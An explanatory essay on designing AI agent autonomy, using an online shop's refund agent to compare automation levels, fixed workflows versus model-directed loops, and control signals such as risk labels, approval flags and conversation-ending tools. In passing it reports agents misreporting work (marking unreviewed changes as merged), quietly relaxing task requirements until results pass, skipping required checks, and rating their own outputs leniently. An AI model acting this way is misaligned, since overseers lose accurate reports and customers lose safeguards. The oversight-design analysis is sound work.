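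A shop might not need such a large model. The agents also ran auctions to choose who would present at the weekly research meeting, where reply times and costs hardly varied. The researchers found that three lines of code, which first asked the human team leader and later decided alone, closed these auctions within a few hours of when the full model did. If refund requests are similar and staff reply at a steady rate, one timer is probably enough. Nights and weekends would need another, because staff hardly ever reply then.

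### Attention and skill

All these plans give the person's decision a fixed value, such as 1.0, but in practice that value depends on what the person has been doing in the meantime. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues defend the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation). This well-known finding is that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. It comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of the four researchers helped write.

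The meta-analysis ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and compared that order with people's results, on a scale from −1 (always the reverse order) to 1 (always the same order). As automation increased, routine performance rose (0.51). People's performance when the automation broke down and they had to do the task by hand fell (−0.34), as did their awareness of what was going on (−0.29). These figures measure how consistent the pattern was rather than how large the losses were, because the method counted only which differences were statistically significant. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

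The most useful result for a designer comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. The figure was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is tentative. Still, it suggests that the losses begin when automation chooses the action, and that an employee who reads the evidence and picks the remedy will cope better with the agent's mistakes than one who confirms the agent's choice.

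A single experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, complicates this. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task with different parts automated. Their performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made them worse at recovering when it failed. Automating the choice between options barely improved performance, but it lowered their workload and raised their awareness of the situation. When people and the computer drew up the options together, they did worse than when either did it alone. So it may matter just as much that staff keep issuing some refunds themselves.

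*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) challenged the whole pattern with a more realistic test, in which expert operators performed control tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The predicted trade-off did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because the degree of automation had made no difference in it. The reply has some force, since there can be no trade-off unless more automation brings some benefit. But the evidence for the trade-off still comes mainly from students doing simple tasks, and experienced support staff may well lose less than those students did.

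Trust also affects how well people take over. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), people did worse at resuming a task by hand when they trusted the automation more than they usually did, but only if their general level of trust was average or high. Workload made no difference. Macnamara (2026) expects the problem to be greater with AI. The automation in the early studies followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input, whereas AI systems adapt to their input and often imitate expert judgement. People may therefore favour an AI's information over a person's even when it is less accurate. This argument extrapolates from older systems, but a language model's fluent case summary seems likely to discourage an employee from opening the photo.

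A single laboratory session can reveal lapses of attention, but experiments this short reveal less about the loss of skill, which happens over months. Skill loss is a particular concern for the shop because, if its agent resolves the ordinary cases, staff see only the difficult ones and new employees never learn what an ordinary case looks like. The shop could send a random share of routine cases to staff. This would take some time, but it would keep staff in practice and record how people decide the cases that the agent usually handles.

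Moving control back and forth may itself help. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 of industrial systems that reallocated tasks between people and machines during work. These systems reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when an event or the person's own state triggered the change and the system made it visible. An agent that takes back a refund decision after 15 minutes should therefore tell the employee, who might otherwise open the case an hour later and decide it again.

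### The dispute over levels

Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) reject levels as a basis for design. They argue that autonomy is not a single quantity, and that a scale hides how much the person's work and the machine's depend on each other. In the espresso machine example, the employee's approval is at level 5 with or without the photo attached, but the photo changes what the approval means.

Jamieson and Skraaning object instead that levels of automation do not predict what will happen. They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They conclude that nobody can deduce from laboratory results how people will perform in a power plant, and that researchers should study such workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find.

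Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, responds to similar doubts about whether the scheme is useful to designers. He argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can resolve some of them. This modest defence is probably the right one. A level is a compact way to state what happens to one decision when a person agrees, objects or stays silent. The shop has to measure separately how often its employees will catch a wrong refund.

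### Levels for AI agents

The idea of levels has returned with agents built on language models. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role. The table applies them to the shop, with an employee as the user.

| Level | User's role | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee runs the case, and the agent drafts a reply when asked. |
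| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the case, and the employee can take over any part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks for advice, which the employee gives in messages. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important action. |
| 5 | Observer | The employee can read the log and switch the agent off. |

A collaborator (level 2) can take over the agent's work directly, while a consultant (level 3) may only be able to pause it and request changes. At level 5 the person has only an emergency switch. At higher levels, then, the person makes fewer decisions and has fewer ways to take one back. A designer does not have to reduce both together. The shop could let its agent handle most cases unaided and still give staff a button to take over any conversation.

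Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability. They also separate it from agency, which in their usage depends on what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user has low autonomy and a lot of agency. The shop can therefore make its agent safer either by removing the refund tool or by requiring approval to use it.

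The scheme does not fit the shop exactly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a support chat is the customer, but an employee whom the customer never sees approves large refunds. The agent may be at level 5 for the customer, who cannot redirect it, and at level 4 for the staff. It may also need different levels for looking up a parcel and making a payment, which is why Parasuraman and colleagues rated each function separately.

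To find an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose running it on a set of tasks with no help, then with approvals only, then with advice, until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. The procedure fails to separate autonomy from capability, a distinction they draw themselves. An agent that could issue a refund alone but always waits for approval fails the first round, as does one that doesn't know how to issue a refund. An outside body could use such tests to issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new model or tool would invalidate the certificate, since either can change when the agent turns to a person.

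Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply adjustable autonomy differently in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, varying how much of a procedure the model has to invent. They gave groups of language models coordination puzzles, such as choosing colours so that no two neighbours in a network match. Some groups received only the task, some also received parts of a known algorithm in pseudocode (a program outline written for people), and others received the whole algorithm. Partial pseudocode worked best overall and consistently beat the task description alone, although some models hardly responded to any guidance.

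## Who chooses the next step: fixed workflows and model-directed loops

The pseudocode in that experiment was advice that a model could depart from. A shop can also write its procedure as a program that runs the steps itself and calls the model only where a step needs language or judgement. Engineers call this a workflow. In the loop described at the start, the model picks each step and the code carries it out.

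In 2024, the coding tool Agentless sent every bug through one fixed series of stages, while SWE-agent let the model try something, read the result and choose what to do next. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, calls who drives the loop arguably the most fundamental difference between them. In its examples, the user drives Aider, the surrounding software drives AutoCodeRover, and the model drives OpenHands.

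### One late parcel in three designs

On a Friday, a customer writes that a kettle was due on Tuesday and that she is moving house tomorrow. The shop refunds the $5 delivery fee when a parcel is at least two days late, and it confirms a customer's identity before changing an address. As a workflow, its code might look like this:

```
topic = model("What is this message about?", message)
if topic == "late delivery":
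    order  = find_order(customer)
    parcel = track(order)
    if days_late(order) >= 2: refund_delivery_fee(order)
    send(model("Write a reply", message, order, parcel))
```

The customer gets her $5 and an apology that gives Monday as the new delivery date. The workflow handles every late parcel this way, using two model calls. But on Monday the kettle will arrive at a house she has left. The model may well detect this problem while writing the reply, but it can only write text at that point, and the workflow has no step for redirecting a parcel.

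In a model-directed loop, the model requests the order record, then the tracking record, and then the customer's new address. When she replies, it requests a redirect and then confirms the change. This takes five model calls and solves her actual problem. However, the model might omit two steps that the shop requires. It may never refund the delivery fee, because nobody mentioned it, and it may redirect the parcel without confirming the requester's identity, which could let a thief take it.

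A hybrid puts the required steps in code and leaves the rest to the loop:

```
confirm_identity(customer)
order  = find_order(customer)
parcel = track(order)
if days_late(order) >= 2 and not order.fee_refunded:
    refund_delivery_fee(order)
run_loop(model, message, order, parcel, tools=[redirect, cancel, hand_over])
```

The code must check `fee_refunded` because it runs each time the customer writes. The model now starts with the facts and can redirect the parcel, cancel the order or pass the case to staff. It cannot skip the identity check, because that check finishes before the model produces anything.

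### The case for code

Salesforce, which sells software for customer service, moved its Agentforce product from a model-directed loop to a hybrid. In the old version, the model made every decision from the customer's latest message, and the software kept no record of which mandatory steps were complete. Agents lost details from earlier in the conversation or returned to steps the customer had already finished, and developers had no way to enforce a sequence. Even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to the model. Salesforce gives no failure rates, and it describes the old product to recommend the new one. Still, one would expect these faults in a loop that stores nothing about its progress.

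In the new version, generally available since February 2026, developers write agents in Agent Script, a language that combines conditions and actions that run as code with prompts for the model. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code checks the accounts, the amount, the limit and the balance. The transfer tool does not appear in the model's list of tools until a variable records that the checks have passed. Salesforce tells developers never to let the model set that variable, because the order of steps would then depend on the model again.

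Code can also run more often than a developer expects, or not run at all. In Agent Script, the block that runs before the model also runs again after every tool call, so a payment placed there could go out twice. The software skips the block of checks that follows the model's work whenever the model uses an action that displays its result directly. A developer who has not read the documentation on this could think a check is mandatory when some conversations never reach it.

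Will Larson describes a smaller case in *Building an internal agent*. Programmers at Imprint, where Larson worked, posted code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson set up a model to read the last ten messages, look up each change and mark the finished ones as merged. This worked well, except that the model sometimes marked changes as merged when they were still waiting for review, and then nobody reviewed them. Larson's team added a setting that lets a Python script control a task instead of the model. The script has the same tools as the model and can call a model when necessary. The team still starts every task with the model in control and rewrites as scripts only those that prove unreliable or slow. Claude Code can almost always turn the prompt into a script on the first attempt, so a fixed version takes little work once the team knows what the task requires.

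Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a program looping over eight web pages visits each exactly once, whereas a model choosing the next page may fetch one twice, miss another or stop early. The chance of an error grows with the number of steps. A model that takes the right step 99% of the time completes 6 steps without error in 94% of runs and 50 steps in 61%. At 99.9%, the figures are 99% and 95%, so a stronger model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

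The calculation assumes that mistakes can't be corrected, but often they can. If a model writes a faulty program, the tests fail and the model can repair it. But if the model skips an identity check, no error appears to prompt a correction. The argument is therefore strongest for steps whose omission goes unnoticed.

Qi and colleagues also point out that a loop's history grows with every step, while a program can give each call only the material it needs. Their desktop-computer agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two systems probably differ in more than who controls the steps, so the gap does not measure the effect of control alone. Qi and colleagues restrict their claim to tasks with a known structure and accept that exploratory work may go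 better when the model chooses the steps.

### The case for the model

Developers who write a fixed workflow assume they can predict how complicated the solution will be. Lu (2025), in *IACT*, argues that this assumption fails in open-ended work and calls hard-coded workflows "brittle" when a task leaves the expected path, as the customer's move did. In Lu's system, agents create other agents as needed. For example, an agent that is writing a program and needs an unfamiliar code library can start a second agent to read the documentation, even though no developer planned for that. The two agents can then question and correct each other. Lu prefers this exchange to simple retries because an agent whose helper keeps failing may relax the task's requirements, without reporting it, until a result passes. The evidence is qualitative and comes from Lu's own product, kragent.ai.

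Another argument is that scaffolding, the part of the surrounding software that structures the model's work, goes out of date. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to end its work too early as its history neared the maximum length, so engineers added code that reset the history. Anthropic says the assumption behind that code was out of date by the time it ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns outside developers about the same problem.

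Anthropic still builds scaffolding. One of its engineers, who wanted Claude to build complete applications without help, found that work on prompts and harness design raised performance well above the baseline, but the gains then levelled off. The engineer then designed a new structure with several agents. Osmani goes further in *Agent Harness Engineering*, arguing that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one. This is a judgement from experience, and several experiments from 2026 provide relevant evidence.

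### Experiments with the same model

Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, varied only whether code or the model controlled the order of steps. Language models translated old COBOL business programs, averaging about 1,200 lines, into Python. In one condition, code ran the editing, validation and testing stages in a fixed order. In the other, the model chose the tools, their order, the retries and when to stop. The prompts, tools and programs were the same in both.

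| Model | Average share of tests passed: fixed order | Model in charge | Runs that passed every test: fixed order | Model in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

Lwin and Kumar emphasise that the worst runs were better with the fixed order, but only by a point or less for every model. Slightly more runs passed every test with the model in charge, perhaps because it could keep repairing a program. The designs differed far more in cost. The fixed order used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. For programs that process files in sequence, a successful translation cost about $40 with the fixed order and more than $140 with the model in charge.

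Translation has known stages, and tests can check the result. Machine-learning competitions are much more open because the competitor has to work out which approach suits the data. Most harnesses for these competitions treat the work as a search. Code keeps a tree of earlier attempts, picks one to improve and prompts the model for a new version. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared such designs with a single 24-hour session in which the model decided what to try. The software only provided tools, kept the time and prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

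With the open model GLM 5.2, the single session won medals in significantly more competitions than any of four search rules. Extra agents did not help either. On 14 tasks, the single session earned a medal in 55.7% of runs, compared with 45.2% when the software encouraged the model to delegate to helpers, 52.4% with three sessions in parallel, and 33.3% when those three could also message each other. With every frontier model tested, the single session matched or beat four published harnesses run with the same model, hardware and time limit. One harness had a higher average than the single session, but only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the margins of error overlapped.

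The largest improvement in that work came from letting the model run code and inspect files itself, instead of writing a whole program in one reply. The results are evidence against using code to tell a capable model what to try next. They don't mean that harnesses are unimportant, because letting the model run code and inspect files is also a change to the harness.

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) reports the same dependence on the model in tests where models followed written directions to guide a simulated robot through buildings. In the loop, the model decided when to look, move and stop. In two older workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, the software determined when to consult the model and what to do with its answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 routes that the robot completed.

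| Model | Model-directed loop | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 | 57 | 45 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 | 59 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 65 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 62 | 62 |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better inside the workflows, while Claude Fable 5.1 lost 21 points in both. With 100 routes and a single run of each workflow, differences of a few points mean little, but losses of 13 to 21 points with the two strongest models are too large to ignore. Not all of the loss comes from the fixed order, because the systems also gave the models different ways to move.

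The researchers also tested a program that proposes places to walk to. When the tiny Qwen3.5-4B could move only by choosing one of the proposals, its success rose from 5% to 43%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 71% of the time without the program, 70% when restricted to its proposals, and 78% when it could use or ignore them. Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, did better when it had to use the proposals (59%) than when they were optional (51%). A designer who removes a restriction after upgrading the model may therefore want to keep the tool available.

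### Keeping the agent's place in a procedure

None of these tasks involves a company policy, which is what the shop cares about most. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. A model first turns each company's written policy into a graph of steps. Before each reply to the customer, a second model compares the conversation with the graph and finds the first missing step. Code stores the position and sends the agent a message with the next step. The agent still conducts the conversation and requests the tools.

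They compared this guide with a plain loop and with a system that checks only tool calls that would change data. The last three columns give the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Company | Policy rules that require a set order | Plain loop | Check on each change | Workflow guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 3.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
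| Telephone company | 54.0% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The guide helped a great deal where order mattered and hardly at all at the retailer. In telephone support, an agent diagnoses a fault, tells the customer what to try and verifies the result. Much of this doesn't change the company's data, so a check on changes doesn't apply to it. The online shop is probably like the retailer, so it could do without a map of every conversation if it enforces the few steps it requires.

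Much of the benefit came from having something outside the agent track its position in the graph. On a smaller set of 40 telephone tasks, the plain loop succeeded in 25% and an agent with the graph in its instructions in 32.5%. With a second model that had the policy text but no graph, the rate was 35%, and with the full system it was 67.5%. At the retailer, adding the graph to the agent's instructions reduced success from 57.5% to 35%.

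The guide does not strictly enforce its advice. After each customer message, the software blocks the agent's first unauthorised change and sends a correction, but it allows the change if the agent immediately repeats the request. With the simpler check on changes, the agent got all four attempts right on every airline task where it had to refuse, compared with 91.7% of those tasks with the guide. The shop would want a strict limit on the redirect tool as well as a record of the agent's progress.

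### Fixed inspection and changeable workflows

A step can also be mandatory because the model is unreliable. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that predict how materials such as rubber and skin deform. Each program had to satisfy nine physical constraints, such as not creating energy from nothing. Because the models sometimes broke these constraints, the software sent every program to a second model, which returned it for correction if it found a violation. Without inspection, 90% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs and 47% of Kimi K2.5's were valid. With it, the figures were 95% and 60%. Inspection added about $0.25 to a run with the Claude model.

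Tacke and colleagues consider it unsafe for now to let the first model decide when its work needs inspection, though they would relax the rule if models became able to judge their own errors. They did not test optional inspection, so the 90% is evidence for inspecting the work but weaker evidence about who should decide when to inspect it. A related set of runs is more informative on this question, because the inspecting model could use numerical tests of the constraints whenever it was unsure. Claude usually ran one or two tests and sometimes skipped one because it was wrongly confident. Of the programs it approved, 93% were valid, slightly fewer than without the tests. Kimi often ran all the tests, and its figure rose to 83%. If the shop has a quick and reliable test, such as comparing a refund with the price paid, its code should always run it.

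Code can also run a workflow that a model can revise. In *ControlScope* (2026), a fixed workflow solved 13 of 20 tasks. When a reviewing model could change the workflow, the total was 15 or 16 if the reviewer reasoned before answering, and 10 to 13 if it answered quickly. The test is small, but it suggests that a weak reviewer can make a working procedure worse.

Requiring a model to follow certain steps need not make it less inventive. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) studied agents that select training data for other models. On their own, the agents ran the process and improved scores but settled into making small, local changes. The strictest instructions required them to choose a published method in every new round, explain why it applied, adapt it and validate the result. The agents still chose the method and the problem to address, and the researchers report that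 such requirements shifted them from execution to exploration.

Before rewriting anything as code, a team can try a more detailed prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) compared brief instructions with ones that specified file locations and data formats, using the same 12 finance tasks. The detailed version passed more checkpoints on most tasks at a similar cost. But more instructions can also make an agent worse, as in the retailer's result with the graph, so such additions should be tested.

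### What people build

Published workflows tend to put code between the model and the outside world, but many do not. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 workflows published by users of the automation tool n8n. Users draw each workflow as connected boxes, and a language model can be one of them. The researchers traced whether the model's output could lead to an outside action, such as sending an email or changing a database.

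| Route from the model to an outside action | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| Through a logic step, such as a condition or a format check | 41.8% |
| Directly | 26.5% |
| Through a person | 2.8% |
| No route found | 22.7% |
| Not traceable | 6.2% |

These figures overstate how closely the workflows supervise the model. A workflow with several routes is classified by its most supervised route, so a single approval step puts the whole workflow in the "person" row. A logic step may also only tidy the format. In one invoice workflow that Tang and colleagues describe, code repairs the model's output, looks for duplicates and searches the company's records, but never fully checks the extracted details against the original invoice. Many published workflows are probably demonstrations, and a diagram does not show how often each route runs. Even so, few of the workflows were designed to handle mistakes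 by the model. Only 684 had error handling that the researchers could link to the model's output.

### Matching the design to the task

Code is the better choice when the shop knows the order of the steps in advance, especially when nobody would notice a skipped step. For example, a customer who never hears about the delivery fee refund may still leave satisfied. High volume also favors code, because the shop pays for the model's planning in every conversation. The model is the better choice when each step depends on the result of the previous one, provided that it can see and undo its mistakes. Examples include tracing a parcel that three carriers have handled and finding out what a confused customer wants.

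How long a fixed step stays useful depends on its purpose. Search rules, compulsory waypoints and history resets compensated for weaknesses in the model, and stronger models gained little from them or did worse. Inspecting the model's work also compensates for such weaknesses, although Claude Opus 4.7 still benefited from it. By contrast, the shop needs the identity check whoever handles the case, and may later have to prove that it took place.

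The telephone company's result is harder to classify. GPT-5.4 lost its place in the procedure even though it had the policy. Later models may not have this weakness, and a company that uses such a guide can check after each model upgrade by running a few hundred old complaints without the guide and counting the steps the agent misses.

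## The control signals that models emit

Even if a shop hard-codes most of its steps, its software has to act on some of the model's output, such as a request to redirect a parcel or pass a case to staff. The software must therefore turn part of the model's text into a value that an `if` statement can test.

### From text to a branch

Suppose the shop wants the model to rate the risk of each refund, and wants staff to approve the risky ones. The developer adds a required field called `risk` to the refund tool's schema, with "low" and "high" as its allowed values. The model receives this schema with the rest of its tool list. When a customer reports a broken espresso machine, the model generates a string such as this:

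```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": 7140, "amount": 180, "risk": "high"}}
```

The software parses the string into named values and validates them against the schema. It then branches, running different code depending on a value.

```
call = parse(output)                   # text becomes named values
if not valid(call, refund_schema):     # a field is missing or not allowed
    return "error: invalid call"       # the model reads this and can try again
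risk = call.arguments.remove("risk")   # the payment tool does not need it
if risk == "low": pay(call)
else:             queue_for_staff(call)
```

Validation catches a misspelling such as "hihg", but it accepts a "low" that should have been "high". The last two lines also matter, because if the developer had tested for "high" and paid in every other case, a capitalized "High" would release the money whenever validation was missing or too loose.

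Other signals work the same way but go to different parts of the software. The table's rows for risk labels, ending a conversation and wake-ups describe products covered below, and the other rows describe how the shop's own software might work.

| Signal | What acts on it | Effect | If it is missing or malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" | Agent loop | The run ends. | The run continues until it reaches a limit. |
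| Risk label | Permission check | A risky action waits for a person. | The check treats the risk as unknown and asks a person. |
| Request for wider permission | Permission check | A person or a second model considers the request. | The old limits still apply, and the action may fail. |
| Reasoning effort | Code that calls the model | The model thinks for longer or less long on the next step. | The code uses its default setting. |
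| Choice of model or specialist | Code that starts models | Another model takes over the task. | The current model continues. |
| Handover to a person | Staff queue | An employee receives the case. | The customer stays with the agent. |
| End of conversation | Chat interface | The chat accepts no more messages. | The chat stays open. |
| Next wake-up | Scheduler | A new run starts at the chosen time. | The scheduler tries once more, then stops. |
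| Silence | Code that sends messages | The customer receives nothing. | The customer receives whatever the model wrote. |

A model needs a signal for choosing not to reply, because most loops send its last text to the user. Without one, a customer who writes "thanks, bye" might receive the message "No reply needed." The loop described at the start treats a missing tool call as "done", so if the parser mistakes a garbled call for ordinary text, the run ends early.

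An ordinary action can also serve as a request for wider permission. Claude Code, for example, can retry a command outside its sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if the user has blocked reads outside the project's folders, a retry that needs approval goes to a person even in the mode that otherwise skips permission checks.

### Cline's approval flag

Cline is a coding agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode*, the model sets a two-valued flag called `requires_approval` for each command it writes, based on the command and its arguments. Cline has no fixed list of safe commands. Running tests and listing files commonly count as safe, while installing packages and deleting or moving files commonly require approval. The documentation calls these "examples, not guarantees", so a programmer cannot rely on any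 particular command being flagged for approval.

The user's settings determine what the flag does.

| Setting | Command without the flag | Command with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic approval of commands | Cline asks. | Cline asks. |
| "Execute safe commands" | Cline runs it. | Cline asks. |
| "Execute all commands" as well | Cline runs it. | Cline runs it. |
| "YOLO mode" | Cline runs it. | Cline runs it. |

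The flag matters only when "Execute safe commands" is enabled on its own. Then a harmful command that the model fails to flag runs without confirmation.

A model that has read a project's files might catch a dangerous command that a fixed list would miss. The command `npm test`, for example, runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, so a list of command names cannot distinguish a harmless script from one that wipes a database. The shop could use both methods, with code comparing the refund with the price paid and the model flagging inconsistencies in a customer's story.

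### OpenHands' risk labels

The coding agent OpenHands uses a label with more levels. OpenHands' *Security* describes how the software adds a required `security_risk` field to every tool that can change something. The model fills in the field when it writes the call. The software then extracts the label, stores it with the action and passes it to a confirmation policy, which is code that determines whether to ask the user. Since the label comes with the tool call, OpenHands doesn't need a second model call to get it.

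| Label | Examples | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | Reading files, searching | Runs the action |
| MEDIUM | Editing files, calling outside services | Runs the action |
| HIGH | Deleting files, running system commands | Asks the user |
| UNKNOWN | Actions that nothing has assessed | Asks the user |

The developer can lower the threshold so that actions rated MEDIUM or LOW also require confirmation, or exempt actions rated UNKNOWN. OpenHands treats an action that reaches the policy without a label as UNKNOWN, so by default it requires confirmation.

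These definitions suit programming better than retail. A refund is a call to an outside payment service, so a model that applied the table literally would label it MEDIUM, and the default policy would allow the $180 refund without anyone's approval. The shop would have to write its own definitions, for example that any payment above $50 is HIGH. Code that reads the amount is better than a label for a limit that simple.

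The confirmation policy works the same way wherever the label comes from. OpenHands can also send the conversation and the pending action to an outside service, Gray Swan's Cygnal, and convert the returned score into the same levels. This takes an extra request, but a developer may prefer it because models are lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

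### Ending a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end chats in its consumer apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a precaution in case the models have some form of welfare, though the company is highly uncertain whether they do. Claude should end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It should not end one if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

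The signal closes only the current chat. The user can send no more messages in it, but can edit an earlier message and continue from there, start a new chat immediately, or use other chats on the account.

Claude Code now has a similar tool called `EndConversation`. Claude may use it when a user continues to send abusive messages after a clear warning, or when the user asks to end the session and then confirms. Anthropic specifies that swearing, general frustration and a task going badly do not qualify. Calling the tool locks the session, which stays locked if the user reopens it. A script that tries to resume the session gets an error code, so it does not treat the ended run as a success.

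Users cannot block this tool with permission rules as long as Claude has at least one other tool, and their hooks do not run for it. Anthropic's reasons are that the tool only ends the conversation, and that such a safeguard works only if the session it applies to cannot turn it off.

The shop would have to be more careful about what the signal affects. The shop may still owe $38 to a customer who abuses the agent over a cracked kettle. If ending the chat also closed the case, the agent would in effect have denied the customer a refund. The code should close the chat and leave the case open for staff.

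### Choosing when to wake up

Claude Code's `/loop` command repeats a prompt, such as a request to check whether a build has finished. Anthropic says that if the user doesn't set an interval, Claude picks a delay of one minute to one hour after each pass. It chooses a short delay while a build is finishing and a longer one when nothing is pending. The software displays the delay and Claude's reason for it.

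To end the loop, Claude calls the `ScheduleWakeup` tool with `stop: true`, which cancels the next run. If Claude neither sets a new time nor stops the loop during a run, the software schedules one more run about 20 minutes later. If Claude does not set a time in that run either, the loop ends. This allows the loop to recover from one forgotten signal without continuing indefinitely. The loop also expires after seven days.

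The shop's agent could use the same arrangement to follow a late parcel, checking every ten minutes while the van is out and every hour overnight. How long to wait between checks is a good decision to leave to a model, because a poor choice wastes some money or brings the news a little late but does not change what the customer is entitled to.

Claude can also set a longer timeout for a slow command. By default, a command that the user is waiting for gets two minutes, and Anthropic caps the timeout at ten unless the user changes the settings. Developers could handle reasoning effort similarly, by letting the model output a "high" effort setting for the next step and having code apply it if the budget allows. But the model would have to judge how hard a step is before working on it.

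### Reading a signal from the model's internal states

The signals described so far are all text that a model writes. In *Multi-Head Latent Control*, Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead took signals from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each of its layers computes for each token. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained two small networks, called heads, to interpret the hidden states.

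The Capability Head uses the final layer's hidden states for the text the model has just generated. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the model is to be good enough for the task. If the score is below 0.8, the software gives the task to a larger model. Otherwise, the Resolution Head uses a middle layer to score three alternatives to answering directly: asking for more information, using a tool, and declining because the task is impossible with the means available. If the highest score is above 0.5, the software takes that alternative. Otherwise, it lets the model proceed.

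To train the Capability Head, the researchers had the small model answer questions from a mixture of 120,000 examples. Another language model scored each answer against a reference answer, and the head learned to predict that score from the hidden states. For a model with about 9 billion parameters, generating the data and training both heads took less than a day on one high-end GPU.

The most striking results came from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of multi-step phone tasks, where the Capability Head determined at every step whether the small or the large model should act.

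| Small and large model | Success: small alone | Large alone | Both, with the head | Cost of the large model: alone | With the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B and 32B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 | $2.70 | $0.25 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.56 | $1.49 | $0.21 |

With the Qwen3-VL models, the cost of the large model fell by 90.7% and quality rose by 0.02, a gain too small to mean much. With the Qwen3.5 models, the cost fell by 85.8%, and the system kept five of the eight points that the large model adds. These costs exclude the small model, which the researchers assume runs locally for free. The smaller Qwen3-VL model made 3,667 calls with the head, so anyone who pays for both models would save less. On the other benchmarks, with seven pairs of models, costs fell by 27% to 53%, and average scores were at most 0.03 below those of the large model alone.

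Ghasemabadi and colleagues also tried a written instruction, telling Qwen3.5-9B not to answer when it was unsure so that the larger model could take over. It declined to answer in only 4 of 1,581 tasks that required finding items on a screen, and in 28 of 1,000 general knowledge and reasoning questions. On the screen tasks, its score stayed at 0.47, compared with 0.64 when the Capability Head decided when to hand over. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In this test, the hidden states contained information that the model's text did not, though a test of one small model and one instruction isn't conclusive.

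This method requires new heads for each new model and access to the hidden states, which companies that sell models over the internet generally do not provide. It also measures a model's ability rather than the risk of its actions. For example, a model may be able to issue a refund that the shop does not owe.

### Measuring how often a signal is wrong

The shop can check how reliable a signal is by comparing it with labels that the model cannot influence. Suppose employees review 1,000 refund requests without seeing the model's risk labels and judge that 50 needed approval.

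| | Needed approval | Did not need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the refund | 40 | 95 |
| Model did not flag it | 10 | 855 |

```
false-negative rate = 10 / 50  = 20%    risky refunds that the model let through
false-positive rate = 95 / 950 = 10%    harmless refunds that the model held up
```

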